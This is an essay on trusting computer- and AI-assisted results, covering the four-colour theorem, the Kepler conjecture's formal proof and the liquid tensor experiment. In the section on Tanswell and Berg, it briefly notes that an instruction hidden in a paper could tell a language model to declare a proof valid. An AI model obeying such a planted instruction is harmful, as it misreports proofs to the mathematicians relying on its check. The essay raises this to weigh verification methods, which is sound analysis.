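Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, uses biology to argue that human understanding has limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should give a species little more intelligence than it needs, and early humans did not need to understand the whole of physical reality. Wolpert also thinks that because every other species lacks this ability, we should expect to lack it too. This argument uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability that the next case will match *n* earlier cases without an exception is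 (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or nearly 1 for billions of species.

But the rule treats humans as a random pick from all species. Wolpert accepts that only humans have developed modern science and used it to transform the planet, which makes them an unusual case. The energy argument would also have wrongly predicted that hunter-gatherers' descendants could never discover quantum mechanics. Wolpert treats this as a puzzle, and notes that language, tools and culture have greatly extended human minds. The argument remains useful as a warning that people cannot use what they already understand to judge how much they are missing.

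Chess and Go are evidence against an extreme form of closure, in which people cannot understand a machine's new ideas simply because they did not think of them first. Apparently, grandmasters learned some of these ideas from a few examples, and thousands of Go players learned some over several years. But the games don't show that people can learn everything. Experts cannot explain the longest wins in the endgame tables, even though they have had access to every correct move for decades, and the best Go players still find some AI moves mysterious.

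Neither side has to treat the evidence as decisive. Deutsch's claim covers only what is understandable, so a defender can say that a 500-move win has no explanation for anyone to understand. Refuting the claim would require an idea that other minds learn and reuse but that people can't learn however long they try. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be such ideas, since a weaker version of AlphaZero had learned from concepts that passed the same filter. But the grandmasters saw only four examples of each and had limited time. A stronger test would give them months, the chance to question the program, and new puzzles at the end.

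### When experiment has to do the checking

If an AI system proposes a drug, people have to test it, because no proof checker can establish that a drug works. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which would stop the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. They used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds and tested 99 of the top-ranked ones in the laboratory, of which 51 worked. One of these, halicin, also cured infections in mice. The researchers could test halicin without knowing why the network had ranked it highly, just as anyone could check Cole's factors without knowing how he had found them.

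A valid proof covers every case in the theorem, but an experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A successful drug trial, for example, gives evidence about a certain dose, over a certain period, in patients like those who took part. To predict what will happen in other patients, or in combination with another drug, doctors need either more trials or some understanding of how the drug works. Stokes and colleagues therefore investigated how halicin works. Bacteria need a difference in electric charge and acidity across their membrane to stay alive, and the team found evidence that halicin disrupts it.

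*The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026), by the biologist Matthew Carter, calls results "legible" if people can interpret and use them. Carter points out that chess players already trust programs whose moves make no sense to them, but he worries about scientific discoveries that are much harder to follow. The rules of chess stay fixed, whereas a scientific AI system might replace the concepts people use to describe the world, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. People had generations to absorb those changes, but AI systems might make similar ones in months and communicate them in terms that suit other AI systems. Carter thinks the main danger is that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no human institution can process.

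Carter claims that people cannot use discoveries they cannot interpret, but his own example of metformin suggests that this is too strong. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over about 70 years, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors have only needed to know what it is for, how much to prescribe and which side effects to watch for. But Carter also notes that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. An AI system could produce thousands of candidates with no such history, and laboratories could test only a few of them, so people would need some understanding of the candidates to choose which ones to test.

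Carter wants to help people understand AI discoveries without slowing AI research down. He proposes public collections of AI findings that people can search and question, and AI systems designed to explain discoveries instead of making them. Together these would form a "translation layer" between human and AI science. This layer could leak, as software layers do, because an explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching the discovery it is supposed to explain. Scientists could test an explanation much as Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters, by studying it and then predicting the results of experiments they have not seen.

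## The four-colour theorem: whether a proof must be readable

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether a proof has to be readable. The argument began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem using more than a thousand hours of computer time. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a corner may have the same colour. Each country has to be in one piece, because a map can need a fifth colour if separate parts of a country must match.

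Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours seemed to be enough for any map. He asked his brother Frederick for a proof, and Frederick asked his teacher, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Appel and Haken recounted that neither Frederick nor De Morgan had one.

### A readable proof that was wrong

Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and every later proof has used its plan. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If we remove a country, four colours are enough for the rest. If we can always put the country back without using a fifth colour, the map didn't need five, which contradicts our assumption, so four colours are enough for every map.

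A country with three neighbours is easy to put back, because one colour is left over. If a country has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. In that case, we start from the red neighbour and collect every country we can reach by crossing only red and blue countries.

- If the blue neighbour is not in the collection, swap red and blue throughout it. The red neighbour turns blue, which leaves red free.
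- If the blue neighbour is in the collection, a chain of red and blue countries cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one. So a green-and-yellow collection that starts from the green neighbour can't include the yellow one, and swapping its colours leaves green free.

Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so only the case of five remained. Kempe handled it with two colour swaps. Each works alone, but together they can give the same colour to two countries that share a border. Percy Heawood discovered this in 1890. The proof was short and readable, yet the mistake had gone unnoticed for 11 years. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that Heawood was reluctant to announce the error, partly because Kempe's approach was so elegant.

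### Unavoidable and reducible configurations

To repair the proof, mathematicians considered larger groups of countries, called *configurations*, instead of a single country that has five neighbours. A configuration is *reducible* if the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if such a map would have to contain at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no such map can exist.

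Unavoidable sets come from a counting argument. Count the sea as a country, and assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. If *n* is the number of neighbours a country has, a formula of Leonhard Euler's implies that

sum of (6 − *n*) over all countries = 12

The smallest counterexample has no country with four or fewer neighbours, since Kempe's argument works for those. If we subtract each country's number of neighbours from 6 and add up the results, the total is 12. Only countries with five neighbours contribute a positive amount, 1 each, so the map must have at least twelve of them.

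Paul Wernicke showed in 1904 that at least one of these must border another country with five or six neighbours. A modern proof takes a few lines. Suppose none does, and move a fifth of the 1 from each country with five neighbours to each of those neighbours, leaving it with 0. The countries that receive these fifths all have at least seven neighbours. One with exactly seven starts at −1. Consecutive neighbours around it border each other, and by assumption two countries with five neighbours can't, so at most three of the seven can pass it a fifth. It therefore receives at most 3/5 and stays below zero, and countries with more neighbours end up further below. Now no country has more than zero, but moving numbers around can't change the total of 12, so the assumption was false.

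Nobody could show that Wernicke's two pairs were reducible. Larger configurations are often reducible, but an unavoidable set made from them needs many more members. In a history of the problem, Robin Wilson credits a 1913 paper by G. D. Birkhoff with the first great advance on reducibility. Heinrich Heesch later turned Wernicke's kind of argument into a general method, called *discharging*, and developed a computer test for reducibility.

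The test checks whether every colouring of the ring of countries around a configuration extends to the countries inside, either directly or after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of six countries has 31 colourings, if we ignore which colour is which. A ring of 14, the largest size that Appel and Haken allowed, has 199,291.

### What people checked and what the computer checked

Appel and Haken's list shrank as they removed configurations they did not need. Quanta Magazine gives totals of 1,936 and then 1,482, while Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834. A computer showed that each configuration was reducible, and other programs on other computers repeated the work. People did most of the other half of the proof, which was to show that the set was unavoidable. This half filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check by hand.

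Haken's son described the proof to an audience at Berkeley in 1977. According to Appel's account, repeated in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), listeners over 40 could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

The younger group had better reason to worry. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of the unavoidability argument for a thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several errors that other readers had found. These errors were in the part that people could read, but that doesn't prove the computer's part was more accurate, because readers had no comparable way to look for mistakes there. Appel answered that anyone with doubts could write a new program, type in the configurations and run the test again.

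Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas did something close to this in 1997. They had tried to read the original proof and given up, so they wrote their own on the same plan. It needed only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving the numbers around, where Appel and Haken had used more than 300 rules. They also used a computer for the unavoidability half, so people could check less of the new proof by hand. Mathematicians still accepted it at once. A second team had now reached the result with a different set of configurations and different programs, which anyone could run.

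Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq in 2005. Until then, people had trusted the reducibility programs because they had read and tested them. Gonthier wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved that a configuration is reducible whenever the program returns yes. Coq's kernel then ran the program on all 633 configurations. A sceptic no longer had to trust the earlier programs, only the kernel, the computer that ran it and the formal statement.

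The definitions behind that statement still matter. If they counted a shared corner as a border, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, because all the slices meet at the centre. The theorem would then be false, and the kernel would accept no proof of it. A definition that left out some maps would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. But the definitions are short compared with the proof, and the four-colour theorem needs no advanced concepts.

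### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's result meant changing what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira's reconstruction of the argument comes to this:

1. Proofs have traditionally been convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
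3. A computer run fills the gap, and people trust computers because of experience with how they behave.
4. So the run is an experiment, and people know the theorem partly through experience.
5. Anyone who still calls the result a theorem has therefore changed the concept of proof.

If this is right, people can't know some theorems *a priori*, that is, by reasoning alone. Mathematics would also have some empirical content, and mathematicians would use experiments as well as proofs and could no longer claim that their subject is more certain than natural science.

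The idea that proofs should be surveyable goes back at least to the mathematician David Hilbert, and Ludwig Wittgenstein took it up in notes from the late 1930s. Wittgenstein held that people call something a proof only if it is easy to reproduce and they can tell with certainty whether a reproduction is the same proof. Felix Mühlhölzer, in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), explains that reproducing a proof meant copying it as people copy a picture. Wittgenstein mainly used the idea against attempts to found mathematics on logic, because the full logical proofs are too long to take in. The same objection would apply to Bourbaki's definition of the number 1, which has trillions of symbols.

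By this standard, a formal proof is worse than an ordinary one. But a computer can copy a file of 17 million lines and confirm that the two copies are identical, so this judgement depends largely on whether a person has to do the copying.

Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a whole proof and sometimes for checking every step. Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* later distinguished *local* surveyability, the ability to check the steps one by one, from *global* surveyability, the ability to see why the steps prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since its plan takes a paragraph to explain, but it is not locally surveyable. Tymoczko's argument therefore depends on local surveyability, and the replies to it concern whether every proof needs that.

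### The replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof if a student can't follow it. Likewise, if a computer uses ordinary methods of proof, its result is an ordinary proof even if no mathematician can follow it. The possibility of errors gives people reason to doubt whether the result is a proof, but it doesn't make it a new kind of proof. This answers the claim that the concept has changed. But Tymoczko was also asking how people know that the calculations came out as reported, which Teller's point does not settle.

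E. R. Swart, also in 1980, compared the theorem's proof with other proofs by cases. In each, one shows that a theorem holds if certain cases pass a test, then lists the cases and tests them. The cases may be few enough to check in one's head or too many to check without a computer, with no obvious boundary between. Hume had similarly found no length at which a sum stops being knowledge. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, joke that 1,482 cases may not be beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But checking a single configuration with a ring of 14 means going through almost 200,000 colourings.

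Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new. They argued that anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the person or machine that did it made no slips, and that this belief comes from experience. Their reply removes the contrast between Appel and Haken's proof and earlier ones, but it seriously weakens the traditional view by making much of older mathematics partly empirical too. Dag Prawitz later agreed that people know the four-colour theorem only through experience, and added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

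Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko. He held that Appel and Haken had solved the problem empirically and had not proved a theorem. Secco and Pereira answer that the program is a rule for carrying out a calculation, and that people need to be able to survey the rule, not every use of it.

Shelley Stillwell's comparison of proofs and experiments supports the view that the computer's calculation is not an experiment on maps. When scientists repeat an experiment, a different result may teach them something about the world. If a program found a configuration reducible on Monday but not on Tuesday, everyone would conclude that one of the runs had gone wrong. But whether the computer carried out the calculation correctly is still a fact about a machine, and Tymoczko was right that people learn such facts from experience.

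### Whether trusting a computer makes the knowledge empirical

Tyler Burge questioned in 1998 whether relying on a machine makes the resulting knowledge empirical. A mathematician who proves a lemma on page 3 and uses it on page 40 relies on memory without testing it first, but few people would call the theorem an empirical discovery.

Burge distinguishes two ways a person can have a right to believe something. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that people have a *justification* when they can cite good reasons, but can have an *entitlement* without being able to cite any. Burge thinks people are entitled to trust their memory, and what others tell them, unless they have a particular reason for doubt. He extends this to Appel and Haken's computer, which did what they would have done, only faster. On this view, Appel and Haken know the theorem through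 the reasoning the computer carried out for them, and they don't need "computers are reliable" as a premise. A thermometer is different because it doesn't carry out anyone's reasoning.

One objection is that computers are not enough like memory. People can't reason at all without memory, but they choose which computers and programs to use based on evidence that they work. Appel and Haken had to test their programs. Burge's defenders can reply that the tests only showed that the machine could do the reasoning, and need not become premises of the proof. This is a fair distinction, but it is hard to see why anyone would be entitled to trust a program without evidence that it is reliable. Both sides agree that people would lose the right to believe the result if they discovered a fault like the Pentium's.

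Another difficulty is that Burge's argument applies only to machines that people understand. Appel and Haken could say which configuration their program was testing at any moment, and how. Nobody can explain a neural network in this way if it outputs only that a theorem is true, so the comparison with one's own reasoning fails. The comparison holds if the network writes out a formal proof and a kernel checks it, because people know the rules that the kernel applies. If Burge is right, people could then know a theorem *a priori* without understanding either the proof or the system that found it.

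The trust argument requires that people can know a theorem by relying on a machine. Burge and Prawitz both accept this, so the argument does not depend on which of them is right about whether such knowledge is empirical. They also disagree about whether people need evidence that the machine works, but for proof checkers that evidence is available.

### Whether AI-written proofs can give mathematical justification

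In 2025 Tanswell and Berg argued that AI-written proofs can't give properly *mathematical* justification, however reliable AI becomes. They point out that mathematicians want more from a proof than reliability. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses randomly chosen numbers to test whether a larger number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most one time in four, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. Mathematicians don't count this as a proof, though it is less likely to mislead them than many published proofs. Kenny Easwaran explains that a proof must convince an expert who considers only its steps, whereas the test also relies on the numbers having been chosen at random.

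Tanswell and Berg then adapt a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only added numbers below a certain size. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results up to that size and different ones after it. A language model learns from a finite set of examples, so it may have picked up a rule that differs from ours in an untested case. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. The puzzle applies to people too, but people share a biology and a culture, and we know from long experience that they rarely diverge in this way. Language models have made errors that no competent mathematician would make. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's good record makes its proofs only highly likely to be correct, as passing the Miller–Rabin test makes a number only highly likely to be prime.

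They also argue that checking can't close the gap. Human checkers have to watch for rare errors that could be anywhere in a fluent text, and this gets harder as errors become rarer. Tanswell and Berg call this a "reverse centaur", a term from the writer Cory Doctorow, because people support a machine that does the thinking. Before a proof assistant can check an ordinary proof, a language model has to translate it into formal language. The model might mistranslate the proof, add an assumption or produce something trivial. Someone could even hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to declare the proof valid.

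The argument about human checking is strong. Kempe's proof was short and he was trying to be clear, but readers missed an error in it for 11 years. This is also a good reason not to rely on an AI-written proof in ordinary language just because it reads well.

The argument about proof assistants is much weaker, because it assumes that the proof must be translated faithfully. If a model mistranslates every step but still produces a formal proof that the kernel accepts, the theorem is true as long as the formal statement is right. If a model had learned quaddition instead of addition, the kernel would reject the first step that misused addition, because it applies written rules. A hidden instruction in English might mislead a language model but would have no effect on a kernel. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, so people can check for extra assumptions. The Hindustan Times notes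 that Lean's checker is a quite different kind of software from the statistical models that write the proofs.

The remaining danger is a mistranslated statement. Tanswell and Berg recognise that a model might subtly trivialise a theorem and its proof together. People still have to read the statement and its definitions to rule this out, but they can write the statement themselves before the AI system starts work. Tanswell and Berg's argument about rejections is stronger. If a kernel rejects a translated proof, the original may still be valid, since there are many ways to translate a good proof badly.

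Their special standard of mathematical justification is also hard to define. They acknowledge that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, is too long for any one person to survey. Experts believe it contains many small errors that they could fix. Mathematicians still accept the theorem, as they accept the four-colour theorem. If neither result meets the standard, then mathematicians don't use that standard to decide what they know. A better argument for it is that reading a proof should bring understanding, which a kernel's check doesn't provide.

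### The theorem in 2026

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), posted in March 2026, gives another proof of the theorem and a faster way to colour maps. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one place in a map where the colouring problem could be reduced to a smaller one. A program had to find that place, make the map smaller and start again, which takes about *n*² steps for a map with *n* countries. Inoue and colleagues proved that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they are far enough apart to deal with together. This cuts the work to about *n* log *n* steps. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

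In Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*, Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, compares reducible configurations to handles and says nobody knew that a map had so many. They turn up even in the "flat" regions that earlier proofs had ignored, where every country has six neighbours. The team is now using its methods to study maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. So people have learned something about maps that they can use elsewhere, which is part of understanding.

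However, the proof is much larger than its predecessors. It uses 8,202 configurations, none of which a person has to look at. The computer also handles more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups that it can process together. All the checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores.

Inoue and colleagues intend people to read the argument and the programs, and a computer only to run the programs. They have not produced a formal proof. That would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, the language of their programs, and the calculation is much bigger than Gonthier's. They asked Google's Gemini to check their work but say that this does not guarantee it is correct. The new facts about maps therefore have less support than the theorem, which Gonthier proved formally.

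Nobody seriously doubts the theorem now, but Inoue and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that every correct proof still used a computer. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Robin Thomas wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find the proof with 633 configurations. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proofs show that every configuration on a long list is reducible, but they give no common reason why. Mathematicians found a short proof of the theorem about Pythagorean triples after ten years, but after fifty they have not found one for the four-colour theorem. Cook thinks there may never be a proof that shows a reader why four colours are enough. Thomassen is still looking for a proof that doesn't need a computer.

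## The Kepler conjecture and the liquid tensor theorem: authors who wanted a machine check

Appel and Haken had to persuade other mathematicians to accept a proof that relied on a computer. Thomas Hales and Peter Scholze later asked for their proofs to be checked by computer, Hales because his referees had given up and Scholze because he did not fully trust his own proof.

### The proof that exhausted its referees

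In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger fraction of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

The conjecture is hard to prove because a small cluster of balls can be packed more densely than the pyramid. Give each ball the region of space that is closer to its centre than to any other. Twelve neighbours can make this region a regular dodecahedron, of which the ball fills about 75.5%. But regular dodecahedra can't fit together without gaps, so some other balls must have more room. A proof has to show that this extra room always brings the overall density down to the pyramid's or below.

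Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It had about 300 pages of text, and the rest was computation. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, by Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), counts more than 50,000 lines in Hales's own programs and 137,000 in Ferguson's. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. The referees held a three-year seminar in Budapest. They could not read all the code and data, so they tested particular claims, and every claim they tested was essentially correct. In 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. Henry Cohn, a journal editor quoted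 in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), said the referees thought "the proof seemed to work". The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

### How Flyspeck checked the proof

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The name contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team finished in 2014, and a journal published the official account in 2017. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of that account, describes how the check worked.

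The formal statement is short. Take balls of radius 1, and let *N*(*r*) be the number of centres within a distance *r* of a fixed point. For every arrangement there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1,

*N*(*r*) ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

A container of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so *N*(*r*)/*r*³ is roughly the share of the container that the balls fill. Dividing the right-hand side by *r*³ gives π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero as the container grows. The team kept volume and density out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to check.

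The main step of the proof concerns one ball and its neighbours. A neighbour whose centre is at a distance *t* between 2 and 2.52 scores

(2.52 − *t*) / 0.52

A neighbour that touches the central ball scores 1, and one at a distance of 2.52 scores 0. In the grocer's pyramid, each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to score, so the total is 12. The proof has to show that no arrangement scores more.

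If there were a counterexample to the Kepler conjecture, we could look at the neighbours of one of its balls, draw a dot for each, and join the dots that are close together. The resulting network would have to satisfy a long list of conditions. A program lists all 18,762 networks that do, and other programs show that no real balls could produce any of them. These programs replace difficult conditions with easier ones. For example, to show that *x* + *x*² ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 2 can't both hold, we can replace *x*² with *y* and keep only the fact that *y* is at least 4. Then *x* + *y* is at least 6, which contradicts the first condition.

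The proof also relies on nearly a thousand inequalities about lengths and angles. A computer can't test an inequality at every point, so it calculates with ranges of values. For example, it might have to prove that *x* − arctan *x* is positive whenever *x* is between 1 and 2. Arctan *x* is then between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference is between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out a negative value. If the computer treats 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 separately, the lower limits become about 0.017 and 0.39, which proves the claim. Flyspeck's inequalities have up to six variables, and the team split them into more than 23,000 pieces.

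| Part of the check | What it covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | The argument that links the other parts | About 5 hours |
| List of networks | 18,762 networks | Less than a day |
| Ruling out the networks | 43,078 systems of simplified conditions | About 15 hours |
| Inequalities | More than 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

An ordinary program could check the inequalities in about ten hours. HOL Light takes far longer because it proves the result of every calculation as a theorem. It never uses the processor's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which was the source of the Pentium's errors. Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated this part of the check and got identical results.

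### What the formal work found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The published proof gave one number as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, and it used a constant without defining it.

The most serious error was a gap in the hardest part of the proof. Hales had simplified certain arrangements by sliding a group of balls until it reached a convenient position, but he had not considered that another ball might block the way. His conclusion was correct, but showing that no ball could block the way took about a dozen pages. The referees had missed the gap. People, not a proof assistant, found it while writing out the proof in enough detail to formalise it.

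The project also found a bug in one of the original programs. It had done no harm in 1998, because the calculation never ran the faulty code, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to omit two networks.

Hales rebuilt his proof for Flyspeck. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), he recalls that the text grew to nearly 600 pages as he made it more explicit, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls, and Hales based the new proof on it. The text became much shorter, but the computer had more cases to check. Flyspeck therefore verified the theorem and a new proof of it, and nobody has formally verified the proof that the referees read.

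People gained some understanding from this work. Mathematicians have since used the inequality about scores to settle two other open problems about packing balls. But the proof still eliminates the 18,762 networks one at a time, which does little to explain why the pyramid is best.

One step of the check depended on people. The team verified the list of networks in Isabelle and everything else in HOL Light. They hand-translated the statement that the list was complete into HOL Light, where they used it as an assumption. Hales calls this step the weakest link in the project.

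### A theorem its author did not trust

Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, won the Fields Medal in 2018. He and Dustin Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the standard way to describe nearness and continuity, because they combine badly with algebra. One example uses two copies of the real numbers, the first with the usual notion of nearness and the second with no two numbers counted as near each other.Em matching each number in the second copy with the same number in the first is continuous, leaves nothing out and sends no two numbers to the same place. In ordinary algebra, such a matching would make the two copies equivalent. Here they are not, but topology has no object that measures the difference between them.

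Scholze and Clausen's *condensed sets* do include such an object. They describe every space by how a kind of fine dust maps into it. For example, 0.0999… and 0.1000… are different sequences of digits but the same number. The sequences alone form a dust of separate points, and gluing together the pairs that represent the same number produces a continuous line.

Condensed sets could replace topological spaces only if they also worked for functional analysis, which studies spaces of functions using the real numbers. The liquid tensor theorem shows that they do. It implies that the usual operations of algebra on *liquid* vector spaces always give liquid results. In the terms used earlier, the theorem would be the interface of a new layer, because mathematicians could prove facts about functions by algebra without repeating the difficult estimates in its proof.

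Scholze explained his doubts in *Liquid tensor experiment* (Scholze, 2020), which he posted on December 5, 2020, on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading his lecture notes, but as far as he knew, they all stopped before the proof. The central statement has the form "for every *a* there is a *b* such that for every *c* there is a *d*…", and the constants have to be chosen in the right order. If people used the theorem without reading its proof, they might never find a mistake in it.

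He also knew he could be persuasive when wrong. He had twice received full marks for incorrect solutions in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, some top mathematicians accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up.

Scholze wrote that for a theorem this important, being 99.9% sure was not enough. His caution is reasonable, because a field that rests on 100 theorems, each 99.9% certain, has about a 10% chance of relying on a false one.

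Peter Scholze publicly challenged people to formalise the proof of the liquid tensor theorem. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the work, had asked him to make the request in public. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Commelin feared spending two years on the project only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it.

### Blueprints and the division of labour

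Commelin's team worked from a *blueprint*, a plan that states every definition and lemma separately and shows which results depend on which. *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, revised 2023) is based on Scholze's lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded.

A much smaller theorem shows how this lets people share the work. The square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8. In Lean, one person can prove this from a lemma that nobody has proved yet:

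```lean
theorem consecutive (n : ℤ) : ∃ k : ℤ, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := by
  sorry

theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) : ∃ k : ℤ, (2 * n + 1)^2 = 8 * k + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, h⟩ := consecutive n
  exact ⟨k, by linear_combination 4 * h⟩
```

The lemma `consecutive` states that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even, and the word `sorry` marks its missing proof. The second proof uses only the lemma's statement. If *n*(*n* + 1) = 2*k*, then (2*n* + 1)² = 4*n*(*n* + 1) + 1 = 8*k* + 1. Somebody else can fill the gap later by proving that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, without knowing what the lemma is for. Until then, Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. As Massot's *Why formalize mathematics?* points out, statements that nobody has proved can contain errors, so the guarantee is much weaker until people fill the gaps.

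Flyspeck had worked in a similar way. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi proved short lemmas from a book that Hales wrote for the purpose. A seven-letter code linked each lemma in the book to its formal version. It did not matter who proved a lemma or how, because the proof assistant checked the result.

Commelin (2021) told contributors in January 2021 that his team had formalised the statement of their first goal, and that people could work on two strands independently. The first was the technical core, which Scholze doubted most, and the second was the general theory needed to derive the full theorem from it. On June 5, 2021, Scholze announced that Lean had checked the core. The second strand took another year, because Lean's library lacked much of the algebra needed even to state the theorem. The team finished on July 14, 2022. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor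 Experiment* (2022) credits Commelin, Adam Topaz and 16 other people with the formal work.

Blueprints have since become a common way to run such projects. After using one, the mathematician Terence Tao (2023) wrote that the blueprint matters as much as the formal code, and that mathematicians who know the subject can help write one even with little experience of Lean.

### What Scholze learned from the check

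In his June 2021 announcement, Scholze said the proof was correct apart from some minor imprecisions. In one that had worried him, the argument sometimes needed the smallest member of a set of sizes, but such a set may not have one, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. The repair was small, but he thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem.

The team also simplified the argument. Scholze's version used a construction whose existence depends on a difficult part of topology, but Commelin found that a simpler, fully explicit construction was enough for the core of the proof.

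The check also helped Scholze understand why his proof about the real numbers could use infinite series with whole-number coefficients, which had puzzled him. To check one lemma, the team had to formalise some facts about *convex* shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. This made Scholze realise that using the series turns a problem about non-convex shapes into a much easier one about whole numbers and convex shapes. An example of a non-convex shape is the set of points where √|*x*| + √|*y*| ≤ 1, which contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them.

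This is a gain in understanding by the definition used here, because Scholze could now explain why his proof worked. He also said that while looking for the proof, he could not keep all its objects in his head at once. Commelin said he could formalise it while seeing only one or two steps ahead, because Lean displayed the current goal. Lean in effect held the parts of the proof that would not fit on Avigad's small table. This is good evidence for the abstraction argument, because people with ordinary memories worked through a proof that was too large for its author to keep in mind.

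But the project started with an author, Scholze, who knew the plan and had already decided what the main lemmas should be. He answered questions throughout, and he also recognised what the facts about convex shapes meant for the proof. People who start from a long formal proof by an AI system may have no such plan and would have to work out for themselves what each lemma is for.

The mathematician Ravi Vakil told Quanta Magazine that condensed sets had made a whole range of mathematics much simpler. But Scholze is not sure how widely people will use this new layer of abstraction, because the ideas are complicated and hard to learn.

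### How reliable referees are

Both theorems were true, so the experts' confidence in them was justified. But the Kepler referees missed a gap in the argument, and most papers get far less attention.

Other errors have got past referees. A journal published a proof of the Kepler conjecture by Wu-Yi Hsiang in 1993, and Hales then found counterexamples to some of its claims. Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) describes how Sébastien Gouëzel found an error that was not easy to repair when he tried to formalise a geometry result by Vladimir Shchur. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem. Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of proof assistants, partly because he worried about mistakes in his own work.

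Human checking often succeeds, too. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and mathematicians found an error in it before publication. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

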